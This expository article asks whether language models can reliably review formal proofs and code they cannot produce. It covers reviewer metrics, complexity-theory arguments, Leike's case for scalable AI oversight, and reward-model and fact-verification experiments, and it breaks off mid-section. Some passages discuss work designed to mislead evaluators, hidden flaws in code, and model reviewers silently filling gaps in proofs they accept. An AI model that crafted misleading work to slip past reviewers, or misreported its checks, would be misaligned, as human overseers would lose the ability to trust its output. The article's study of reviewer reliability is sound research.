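# Whether language models can reliably review formal work they cannot reliably produce

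## What reviewing a formal artifact involves and how reviewers are scored

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write prose, mathematics and computer code on request. People increasingly use them to check work as well as to write it. A mathematician asks a model whether a proof holds, a software team has one read each code change before an engineer does, and AI developers have one model grade another's proofs during training. Models are attractive for this because expert checking is slow. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), grading 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems step by step took more than 500 hours of human labour.

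A formal artifact is a proof, a program, or a precise statement of what a program must do. Unlike an essay, it is either right or wrong, whether or not anyone can tell which. A reviewer is a language model that judges such an artifact. A reviewer that could not have produced a correct artifact itself usually returns a verdict anyway, though a person in that position would often decline to sign off. It is not obvious how far that verdict can be trusted.

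### Three kinds of artifact

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The University of Hawaii's teaching page *An Example of Writing an Augument Based on Formal Logic* proves that the product of two even integers is even. Slightly shortened, the proof is that if m and n are even, then m = 2j and n = 2k for some integers j and k, so mn = 2(2jk), which is even. The argument relies on the reader to know what "even" means and to see that 2jk is an integer.

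People can also write proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks every step mechanically. Lean is the one that matters most for the experiments on language models. It keeps the claim apart from the proof. ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses the sum of two even integers as a beginner's example, and the claim comes to one line:

```
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
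```

In English, the theorem is that if integers a and b are both even, then a + b is even. ZIB's proof adds six lines. It unfolds the definition of evenness, takes numbers s and t with a = s + s and b = t + t, uses s + t as half of a + b, and rearranges the terms.

A specification states in a formal language what a program must do and leaves open how. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, attaches specifications to methods in the form of contracts. Norvell (2020), in *Dafny. Slide set 020 Arrays*, gives a contract for sorting an array of integers. With its helper definitions written out, it amounts to this:

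```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

The `modifies` line allows the method to change the array. Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must hold when the method finishes. One postcondition is that no item is larger than any later item. The other compares multisets, which are collections that ignore order but count repetitions, to check that the array ends up with exactly the items it started with. Contracts may also contain `requires` lines, which are conditions the method's caller must meet.

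Most software has no contract, only a requirement in English. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models a requirement and a Python function and asked whether the function met it, without running anything. A small case of the same kind: the requirement is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the function is

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
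        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

This works on [3, 8, 5]. On [-4, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the list at all.

### What a machine can check, and what it leaves to a reviewer

Lean can show almost certainly that a proof establishes the theorem as formally stated. Its kernel is a small core that only checks proof terms, the fully spelled-out form of a proof. The Lean reference explains that the commands people use to build proofs can be elaborate or even buggy without harm, because each must produce a term that the kernel then checks. A careless or hostile author can still get around this protection, for instance by declaring a false axiom in an imported file. The Lean manual describes increasingly strict checks for such cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. The last check uses a tool called comparator, which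 builds the suspect proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. The manual lists five assumptions that remain even then. Four are technical: that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator's own code works, and that the sandbox is safe. The fifth is that nobody made a mistake in writing the trusted statement or presented it misleadingly.

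Further checking inside Lean cannot remove that last assumption. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) call the kernel a trust boundary. They trace a problem from its informal source through the Lean statement, the model's proof and the kernel to the reported score, and the kernel's guarantee covers only one of those steps. For example, if the problem concerns positive integers but the Lean statement allows zero, the kernel certifies a proof of a different theorem.

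Dafny has the same division. Its verifier proves that a program meets its contract on every permitted input, provided, as the Dafny guide for beginners notes, that the annotations are themselves correct. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the verifier can fail to prove a correct program. But even a successful proof shows only that the program does what the contract states. Without the multiset line above, a method that overwrites the whole array with zeros would pass. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, connect this with the software engineer Barry Boehm's forty-year-old distinction between building the product right, which is all a verifier checks, and building the right product.

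| Artifact | What a machine can settle | What it leaves to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | Nothing directly | Every step, and whether the argument is complete |
| Lean proof | That the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement means what the problem means |
| Dafny program with a contract | That the code meets the contract on every permitted input | Whether the contract demands what its author wanted |
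| Python function with an English requirement | The function's behaviour on the inputs that someone tests | Whether it meets the requirement on all other inputs |

A formal statement is "faithful" if it means the same thing as the original problem or requirement. No verifier can decide whether a statement is faithful, because the original exists only in English. So once the kernel has accepted a proof, a language model adds almost nothing by rereading it, but may add a lot by checking whether the theorem statement is faithful. With informal proofs and ordinary code, the reviewer has to check nearly everything.

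### Verdict, location, explanation and repair

A model reviewing `largest` can do four things. It can give a verdict that the function does not meet the requirement. It can locate the flaw in the line that sets `best` to 0. It can explain that no negative number ever exceeds that starting value. And it can repair the function by starting from `xs[0]` instead. Studies often group these tasks under the term "verification", although a reviewer may manage one and fail at the next.

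Pandit and colleagues tested models on two review tasks using the same solutions: judging whether a solution is correct and finding its first wrong step. They scored each task from 0 to 100, rewarding both accepting good work and rejecting bad work. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging solutions and 69.7 at finding the first wrong step, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.5 to 52.5. Part of the drop came from how the researchers made the request. When they had the models label every step and took the first error from those labels, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini to 62.8. Both models still scored much lower at locating errors than at judging whole solutions.

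Explanations show a similar shortfall. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 machine-written proofs at university level, had experts analyse each one, and scored the models' reviews twice. One score counted only the verdict, while the other also required the reviewer's reasons to agree with the experts' analysis. The share of flawed proofs that reviewers correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the reasons counted. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on reasons that disagreed with the experts' analysis. This may not matter to someone who only wants to keep bad proofs out of a collection, but it matters to an author who has to fix the proof. A correct rejection made for the wrong reason may also be partly luck.

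A reviewer's verdict depends on what else the prompt requests. Jin and Chen asked for a bare yes or no, then for a verdict with an explanation, then for both plus a fix. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36% of correct functions under the first request and 88% under the last. Repair can also lead reviewers to accept incomplete proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found reviewers that silently supplied a missing argument and then accepted the proof as though its author had included that argument. A score for one of these tasks therefore cannot be used as a score for another.

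### Acceptance rate, catch rate and the scores built on them

Scoring a reviewer requires a rule for what counts as flawed work, and researchers use different rules. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as wrong if any step is wrong or builds on a wrong step. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a notation slip. Naik and colleagues use competition proofs that humans graded from 0 to 7 and, in their main analysis of two of their three datasets, treat any grade below 7 as incorrect. A reviewer that accepts work with minor errors will therefore seem too lenient under some rules but not others.

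Two rates describe a reviewer's verdicts. The acceptance rate is the share of correct artifacts that the reviewer accepts, and the catch rate is the share of flawed artifacts that it rejects. Many papers call these the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), while Amster and colleagues call them "confirmed recall" and "disputed recall".

A false alarm occurs when a reviewer rejects a correct artifact or reports a flaw that is not there. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and comments on them. Experts found 56 of 137 proofs fully correct; the system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it accepted 41 (73%). The second kind of false alarm is harder to see in the statistics, because under verdict-only scoring a reviewer that rejects a flawed proof by pointing to an imaginary gap still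 gets credit for a catch.

Researchers like to report one number, and there are two common ways to combine the rates. Macro recall, which some papers call balanced accuracy, is their ordinary average. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{acceptance rate} \times \text{catch rate}}{\text{acceptance rate} + \text{catch rate}}$$

The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. A reviewer that accepts everything has an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, so its macro recall is 50 and its Balanced F1 is 0. Real reviewers come closer to this than one might hope. In the verdict-only scores of Kong and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and caught 37.9% of invalid ones. That makes a macro recall of 67 and a Balanced F1 of 54. (The figures from Pandit and colleagues above are Balanced F1 scores too. The ordinary F1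 of statistics textbooks is a different quantity, and some papers on proof checking write "F1" when they mean the balanced version.)

Neither summary score shows whether a reviewer tends to reject correct work or accept flawed work. A reviewer that accepts 90% of correct work and catches 60% of flawed work gets the same scores as one that accepts 60% and catches 90%, though almost everyone would prefer one to the other. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) therefore uses the share of flawed work caught as its primary measure. Naik and colleagues also test repeatability by giving a reviewer the same proof three times and recording how often all three verdicts agree. Smaller open models came within about 10 points of the leading ones in macro recall, but were up to 25 points less consistent.

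Some papers also use "positive" to mean that the artifact is correct, while others use it to mean that the reviewer has found an error. Kong and colleagues, Jin and Chen, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) use "false positive" for a flawed artifact that the reviewer accepts. Naik and colleagues use it for a correct proof that the reviewer rejects.

| What happened | "Positive" means correct (Kong and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, Jin and Chen) | "Positive" means error found (Naik and colleagues) |
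|---|---|---|
| Correct artifact accepted | True positive | True negative |
| Correct artifact rejected | False negative | False positive |
| Flawed artifact rejected | True negative | True positive |
| Flawed artifact accepted | False positive | False negative |

A "false positive rate of 10%" can mean that a reviewer accepted 10% of incorrect artifacts or that it rejected 10% of correct ones. The terms "acceptance rate" and "catch rate" avoid this ambiguity.

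### How much an acceptance is worth

Someone who relies on a reviewer usually wants to know how much of the work that passed is right. Neither rate gives this directly, because it also depends on how much of the work was right to begin with.

Balanced F1 does not show what share of the proofs a reviewer accepts are correct, because that share also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are correct. A reviewer that accepts 80% of correct proofs and catches 75% of flawed ones has a Balanced F1 of 77, slightly better than the best verdict-only score that Kong and colleagues recorded. If 20 of 100 submitted proofs are correct, it accepts 16 correct proofs and 20 flawed ones, so only 44% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If 80 of the 100 are correct, it accepts 64 correct proofs and 5 flawed ones, so 93% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

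If p is the share of correct work in the pile, then

$$\text{share of accepted work that is correct} = \frac{p \times \text{acceptance rate}}{p \times \text{acceptance rate} + (1-p)(1-\text{catch rate})}$$

Statisticians call this share precision. Lu and colleagues subtract the author model's accuracy from it and call the difference "verifier gain", the improvement a user would get by asking the author model for new answers until the reviewer accepts one. In the example, the gain is 24 points for the poor pile and 13 for the good one. The reviewer therefore helps more with the poor pile, but most of the proofs it accepts from that pile are still wrong.

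Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable in the poor pile. There the reviewer rejects 60 flawed proofs and 4 correct ones, so 94% of its rejections are deserved. In the good pile it rejects 15 flawed proofs and 16 correct ones, so about half of its rejections are wrong.

The poor pile, in which only 20% of submissions are correct, is the relevant one wherever models write work that they cannot reliably get right. A reviewer that accepts 80% of correct proofs would need to catch about 98% of incorrect ones for 90% of the accepted proofs to be correct. The highest verdict-only catch rate that Kong and colleagues report is 74%. This calculation treats both rates as fixed, but in practice they vary. Pandit and colleagues found that mistakes by the weakest of their three author models were the easiest to catch, so reviewers may accept fewer incorrect proofs than the calculation suggests when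 a pile is poor because its author is weak. That finding gives no reason to expect the same when the pile is poor because the problems are hard.

### Two readings of "cannot reliably produce"

The claim that a model cannot reliably produce some kind of work can refer to its average performance or to a particular item. In the first sense, one might say that GPT-5.5 cannot reliably write proofs for doctoral qualifying-exam problems, because at its highest setting it scored 48.9 out of 100 on those of Kong and colleagues. In the second sense, the model has tried a problem, failed, and now has to judge someone else's solution to it.

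Most published comparisons use averages. For example, Lu and colleagues found across 21 models that better problem-solvers tend to be more accurate reviewers. Researchers also use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model judges answers to a task and how well it produces them. These averages describe a model's overall performance, but they don't show whether it can review the particular problems it cannot solve. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, then judges one proposed solution to each and gets 75 verdicts right. It seems to review better than it solves, but it could get the same score by judging perfectly on the 50 problems it can solve and guessing on the other 50. Its reviews would then be worthless on the problems it cannot solve, which are the ones where reviews are needed, and comparing averages would not reveal this.

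Only an item-level comparison directly tests whether a model can review work it cannot produce. It sorts the problems by whether the reviewer can solve them and computes the acceptance rate and catch rate on the unsolved ones alone. Pandit and colleagues made a partial version of this comparison. They had three models check their own solutions and, for each solution, compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share it judged correctly. The share judged correctly was nearly always higher. That is encouraging, but a reviewer can make the two shares equal without checking anything. If it calls every step correct, it agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are correct. A higher share judged correctly means that the model's rejections were right more often than wrong.

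A full item-level test is harder to run. One failed attempt does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, and even two may not, since a model that solves it half the time will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Researchers need repeated attempts and a stated threshold for failure. They also need correct solutions to the problems the model fails, which have to come from a stronger model or a human expert. Without those solutions they can measure only the model's catch rate, and a reviewer that rejected everything would look perfect. The test becomes more difficult as the mathematics gets harder. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), whose title describes the item-level case, studies how to evaluate solutions to research-level problems.

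## Why checking might be easier than producing, and where the argument stops

A model can reliably review work that it cannot reliably produce only if checking that work is easier for it than producing it. The usual case for expecting this borrows from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work different problems take. People seldom write the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

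1. For some problems, a proposed solution is quick to check.
2. For at least some of these problems, no quick method of finding a solution exists.
3. Reviewing a proof, a program or a specification is like checking a solution to such a problem.
4. Language models reliably do tasks that take little computation.

If all four premises hold, models should be able to review some work that they cannot produce. The first premise is true, and most computer scientists accept the second. The last two have much less support.

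### What complexity theory establishes

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that follows the links in a network and visits every point exactly once. A network of 30 points has about 4 × 10³⁰ candidate round trips, and nobody knows a method of finding a valid one that stays fast on every large network. But checking a proposed trip is easy, because it takes only 30 look-ups to confirm that each consecutive pair of points is linked, and a quick check that no point repeats.

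Problems like this belong to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, such as the cycle itself, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

Checking is easy for every problem in NP by definition. The second premise amounts to the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this conjecture a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and theorists have seen it as a warm-up for the harder problem since the late 1970s.

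Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not help much with the third premise. Searching for a fully spelled-out Lean proof of limited length fits the NP pattern well, but Lean's kernel already checks such proofs. The work left to a reviewer fits less well. A Python function comes with no certificate that it meets its requirement on every input, and a theorem statement comes with none that it is faithful to the intended claim. An informal proof is somewhere in between, because its author leaves gaps, and the reader has to produce a small piece of proof to fill each one.

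The fourth premise has a different weakness. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, for an algorithm that makes no mistakes. It does not predict whether a particular model will misread one of 30 look-ups, or whether the problems on a particular exam are harder for that model to solve than to grade.

### Wei's list and Leike's principle

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve: completing a sudoku or crossword, building a website like Instagram, and answering questions whose answers take hundreds of web pages to find but only a few to confirm. Other tasks on his list take about as much effort to check as to solve, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, or writing a data-processing program, where following someone else's code can take as long as writing one's own. Still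 others are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence that would take years to test.

This list is less encouraging for reviewers of formal work than it first looks. The data-processing program, the example closest to code review, is among the tasks where checking has no clear advantage. Whether the Instagram example is easier to check depends on what counts as checking. A layperson can see that photos load, but not whether the site keeps private messages private.

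Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. With an answer key, anyone can grade the final answer to a competition problem, and a good set of tests makes a program quick to check. But somebody has to produce the key or the tests, and neither exists for a new theorem.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that evaluation is easier than generation, and that people could therefore supervise AI systems on work they could not do themselves. AI systems would produce most of the research on making AI safe, and people would mainly evaluate it with the help of other AI systems. Leike reasons that if evaluation is easier, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI that has to generate the work.

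Leike supports the principle with P ≠ NP and with examples from sport, consumer products, employment and academic research. Only the research example includes numbers. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This is some evidence of a real signal, but weaker than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not measure correctness, since both committees may miss the same error.

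In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives a more convincing example. A person may be unable to find the bugs in a large code base, but can easily confirm a bug if an AI assistant points to the faulty line and an input that makes it fail. Leike sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to evaluate them. Level one contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves, and level two contains tasks they can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. A large code base belongs on level two if the assistant finds all the bugs, though Leike acknowledges that it may miss some. At higher levels, the assistants do work that people cannot check directly, and Leike describes knowing when to trust them as a core open problem.

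Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is one's signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Leike suggests that when a reviewer dare not run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Many code reviews by language models resemble this last case, because the model reads the code without running it.

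By January 2026 Leike was more guarded, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that many current methods would not work the same way once people no longer could. The example of the confirmed bug also depends on someone understanding the bug report.

### The halting objection and the replies to it

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the argument from NP is close to circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

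The comparison is not quite equal, because the author only has to write one program and can choose an easy one, whereas the checker has to handle any program. If the author submits a program that prints "hello", checking it is trivial too. This difference does not strengthen the case for optimism about reviewing, because reviewers, like the checker, do not choose what people send them.

Multiplying primes is a more familiar example of the author's advantage. It is easy to pick two large primes and multiply them, but someone who sees only the product generally has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, which is much harder. The check is quick if the author supplies the primes, so the difficulty came from the author withholding information that made the claim easy to verify.

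Defenders of the asymmetry respond to the halting example by saying that a reviewer may reject whatever it cannot follow. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, can send it back and ask for a simpler one. An honest author who can write a program that obviously halts loses nothing by this rule. The reviewer never has to solve the halting problem, because it accepts only programs it can see will halt.

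This is a good answer, but it changes what the reviewer judges from whether the work is correct to whether it is both correct and easy enough to follow. The reviewer's catch rate stays high, but its acceptance rate falls. The drop matters little when a simple alternative exists, as it does for programs that halt, but it may matter a lot for a difficult theorem whose only known proof is beyond the reviewer, because asking again will not produce an easier proof. The rule also requires the reviewer to notice when it can no longer follow the work. In Naik and colleagues' study, the reviewers that silently filled in missing arguments either did not notice this or did not act on it.

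Another reply is that the author should supply a proof along with the program, as in Dafny. Deciding whether an arbitrary program computes a given function is impossible in general, but checking a formal proof that it does is routine. However, this means that the program alone is not enough, and the author has the harder job of writing both. Someone still has to judge whether the specification is right.

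Checking can never be harder than solving, because a checker can always ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. This argument does not help in the cases that matter here, where the reviewer cannot solve the problem.

A third defence, which matches Leike's example of the bug report, is that a single flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. Finding a security hole in a program may take weeks, but the finder can demonstrate it by breaking in. Defenders argue that a meaningful chance of exposing bad work is enough for delegating work to AI. Critics answer that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. A user who has fixed every bug an assistant reported still has to judge whether there are others. Whether a moderate catch rate is enough depends on how much of the submitted work is flawed and how much harm a missed flaw would do.

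The two sides also disagree about what ordinary experience shows. Most people find reviewing a paper easier than writing one. Critics say this is partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that few people would agree to review if missing one carried a terrible penalty. Defenders answer that few people would write if they faced the same penalty for making an error. Both points are fair, and they suggest that reviewing and producing should be compared at the same level of reliability.

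Experience may also mislead because, if some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out, people will mostly fail to notice that such flaws exist. Their apparent rarity is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Defenders of the argument reply that one can test for this in cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, a disputed security hole is real if someone can use it to break in. In contests to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, defenders found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone had shown it to them. This is reassuring about people's ability to confirm flaws, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer would have found the trick unaided, as reviewers of formal work usually have to do.

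### Rejecting takes one flaw, accepting takes every step

These exchanges depend on an asymmetry in reviewing. A reviewer needs only one real flaw to reject a proof correctly, but every step must hold for the reviewer to accept it correctly. One failing input, such as [-4, -2] for the function `largest`, shows that a program is wrong, but no number of passing inputs shows that it is right. Likewise, one bad result that a contract permits shows that the contract is too weak, but no single result shows that it requires everything its author wanted.

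Small errors therefore accumulate when a reviewer checks a long proof. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, all correct, and a reviewer judges each one rightly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It accepts the proof only if it makes no mistake on any step:

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

A reviewer that judges 98% of steps correctly rejects more than half of the correct 40-step proofs it sees. To accept 90% of them, it would have to judge roughly 99.7% of steps correctly. The table gives the chance that it accepts a correct proof for other proof lengths and levels of accuracy.

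| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Suppose that exactly one of the 40 steps is wrong. The same reviewer, at 98% per step, accepts the proof only if it misses the wrong step and raises no false alarm on the other 39. This happens less than 1% of the time, so its catch rate is 99%. Its explanations would be less reliable, because 55% of the flawed proofs would come back with at least one objection to a sound step. Still, its acceptance would be strong evidence that a proof is correct. Given 100 proofs of which 20 are correct, it would accept about 9 correct ones and, on average, fewer than one flawed one.

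Actual models often err in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted nearly all of the valid proofs that Kong and colleagues gave it, but also most of the invalid ones. If each proof had 40 steps, and each invalid proof had one wrong step, these rates would mean that the model objected to fewer than one sound step in a thousand and missed almost two-thirds of the wrong steps. A reviewer can avoid accumulating false alarms by letting doubtful steps pass, but it then catches fewer errors.

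The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is unrealistic. In many proofs most steps are routine and one contains the main idea. A reviewer that misunderstands that idea may misjudge every step that uses it, even if it is accurate on the routine steps.

Accumulated error alone also does not make reviewing harder than producing, because an author who gets each step right with probability 0.98 completes a correct 40-step proof 45% of the time too. The reviewer does not have to find the steps, but the author can choose a proof made of steps it is sure about. Which advantage matters more will vary with the problem and the model, so answering the question requires experiments.

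### A model that could judge cycles but not find them

One experiment tests the claim in nearly its purest form. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied reward models, which are models that score responses so that developers can train or select better ones. An explicit reward model adds a small component that reads a language model's internal representation of a response and outputs a score. An implicit reward model has no such component. Its score depends on how much more probable the response has become under the trained language model than under a reference model, usually the same model before training:

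$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the problem, y is the response, π and π_ref are the two models' probabilities for y, and β is a fixed positive number. The same probabilities determine both what the model writes and how it scores responses, so one might expect it could not learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them.

Razin and colleagues proved otherwise. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ, where δ is greater than zero, if for every problem x in a task, every correct response y⁺ and every incorrect response y⁻,

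$$r(x, y^+) \geq r(x, y^-) + \delta$$

This definition is demanding because it allows no exceptions. Their theorem is that an implicit reward model can meet it even if training multiplies the total probability of writing a correct response by no more than exp(δ/β), a constant. This is possible because the score measures a ratio. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, and training makes each correct answer ten times more likely and each incorrect one very slightly less likely. The scores now separate every correct answer from every incorrect one, but the model's chance of writing a correct answer is still only one in 100 million.

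A model can therefore be a perfect verifier without being what the paper calls an efficient generator. An efficient generator's chance of writing a correct response shrinks at most polynomially as the problem gets longer, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce one. The theorem shows that such a verifier can exist, but not that ordinary training will find it.

The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on Hamiltonian cycles. Each of the 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples used a network of ten points with at least one such cycle. They built each network by starting with a random cycle and adding each remaining possible link with probability 0.2. Each example paired an ordering of the points that formed a cycle with one that did not, and training rewarded the model for scoring the real cycle higher.

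On the test networks, the implicit reward model ranked the real cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. The researchers then asked the implicit model to write a cycle for each of the 1,200 networks, with one attempt per network, and every attempt failed. That result means the model's average success rate at writing cycles was almost certainly below half a percent, even though it could nearly always pick the real cycle from a pair.

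Several features of the task made this easier than reviewing a proof. Each pair contained exactly one real cycle, so the model never had to judge an answer in isolation. The check consists of ten look-ups, whereas a proof may need a different kind of reasoning at each step. Flawed orderings can also be easy to spot, since a random ordering of the points would lack a link at about six of its ten connections. And the model had a thousand labelled examples of this task to learn from. The result does not depend on the hardness of NP problems. Although the task was hard for the model, a ten-point network has only 181,440 possible round trips, and an ordinary computer can try them all almost instantly.

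In the same paper, some trained verifiers did well on examples like their training data but failed on others. In one test, reward models were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both explicit and implicit models ranked every pair correctly on the original wordings. On paraphrases with the same meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. In mathematics, implicit models trained on one collection of solutions ranked 97% of pairs correctly on new examples from that collection but 52% on another collection, which is close to guessing. Explicit models scored 99% on the second collection. Models trained to answer yes or no to whether a response is correct, which is closer to how people use language models as reviewers, scored 92%.

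Razin and colleagues attribute the failure to the implicit models' heavier reliance on particular words. So a model can learn to verify work without learning to produce it, but a high score on familiar material does not show that it has learned to check the substance of the work.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Factual knowledge is a second case in which checking comes first. For *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts about things that do not exist, such as a substance that cures a made-up disease, to control exactly what the models had seen. They wrote 25 facts in each of six subject areas, with ten differently worded sentences for each fact, and trained eight open models from four families on those sentences alone. Throughout training, they asked the models to give the answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") and to judge correct and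 incorrect answers.

In every family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge answers well above chance but gave almost no correct answers of its own. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

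Large commercial models showed a comparable gap on real facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. The gap is large, but these figures are averages, so they do not show how well the model judged the scores it could not recall.

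Davidson and colleagues also found two ways verification can fail while production appears to work. When they changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, declined to answer most questions about poorly documented facts but was less cautious when asked to verify answers to them. A user therefore could not use its refusals to work out which of its verdicts to distrust.

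Recognition should be easier than recall because a model only has to answer yes or no to verify a fact, whereas it has to get a whole name or number right to produce one. The paper distinguishes this factual gap from a computational one, in which checking requires working something out, and from an aesthetic one, such as recognising good prose that one could not write. It traces the computational gap to P and NP and calls solutions to many problems "provably harder" to generate than to check, but for NP problems that depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP.

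Reviewing formal work mostly requires working through steps rather than recalling facts. A model cannot recognise a new proof from training, and even if its training covered every definition and theorem in the proof, it may miss a step that does not follow from the last. The study deliberately used facts that require no chain of reasoning. Greater reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to its results on commercial models, which suggests that the results reflect memory more than reasoning. The finding may still partly apply to review, because a reviewer has to recall whether a cited theorem exists and what conditions it requires. A model may do that better than it could have thought of the theorem itself. Tolerance of superseded answers would make this checking less reliable if it led a model to accept both the correct version of a theorem and a similar false one.

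### The opposite prediction

Some researchers instead expect models to be better at producing work than at checking it. Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues named this idea in *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2024). People who can write an expert proof can usually judge one too, but a model might produce expert work without the understanding that this would imply in a person.

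This is plausible because models learn largely by predicting text that people have written, and textbooks and papers contain far more finished proofs than proofs with their errors marked. A model could therefore get much more practice at continuing correct arguments than at finding the errors in incorrect ones. If the paradox holds for formal work, a model will sometimes solve a problem and then misjudge another solution to it, perhaps because that solution uses an approach the model would not have taken.

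The two patterns can occur in one model, on different problems. Suppose the model that solves 50 of 100 problems and judges one solution to each now misjudges the solutions to ten problems it solved, and correctly judges the solutions to only ten problems it did not solve. It scores 50% on both tasks, although there are ten problems it could only review and ten it could only solve.

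## University-level proofs: the same models as authors and as reviewers

The most direct way to compare reviewing with producing is to give the same models both jobs. Kong and colleagues did this in July 2026 with eleven models and university mathematics. In AdvancedMathBench, the models write proofs for 245 problems (ProverBench) and judge 888 proofs (VerifierBench).

### Choosing the problems and the proofs

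The problems come from undergraduate exams, textbooks, a student mathematics contest, and doctoral qualifying exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. One undergraduate problem is to prove that, for positive semidefinite symmetric matrices A and B, AB = 0 exactly when the trace of AB is zero. The team dropped true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, which a model can get right by guessing. Of the remaining 245 problems, 200 are at undergraduate level and 45 are at qualifying-exam level.

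To find hard cases, the team had several leading models write proofs for each candidate problem, and had Intern-S2-Preview, a smaller open model, judge every proof several times. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its verdicts, which is zero if every verdict is the same and highest if the model accepts the proof half the time. They discarded problems whose proofs it consistently accepted, and kept proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with PhD-level training then checked the problem statements and reference solutions and removed malformed proofs.

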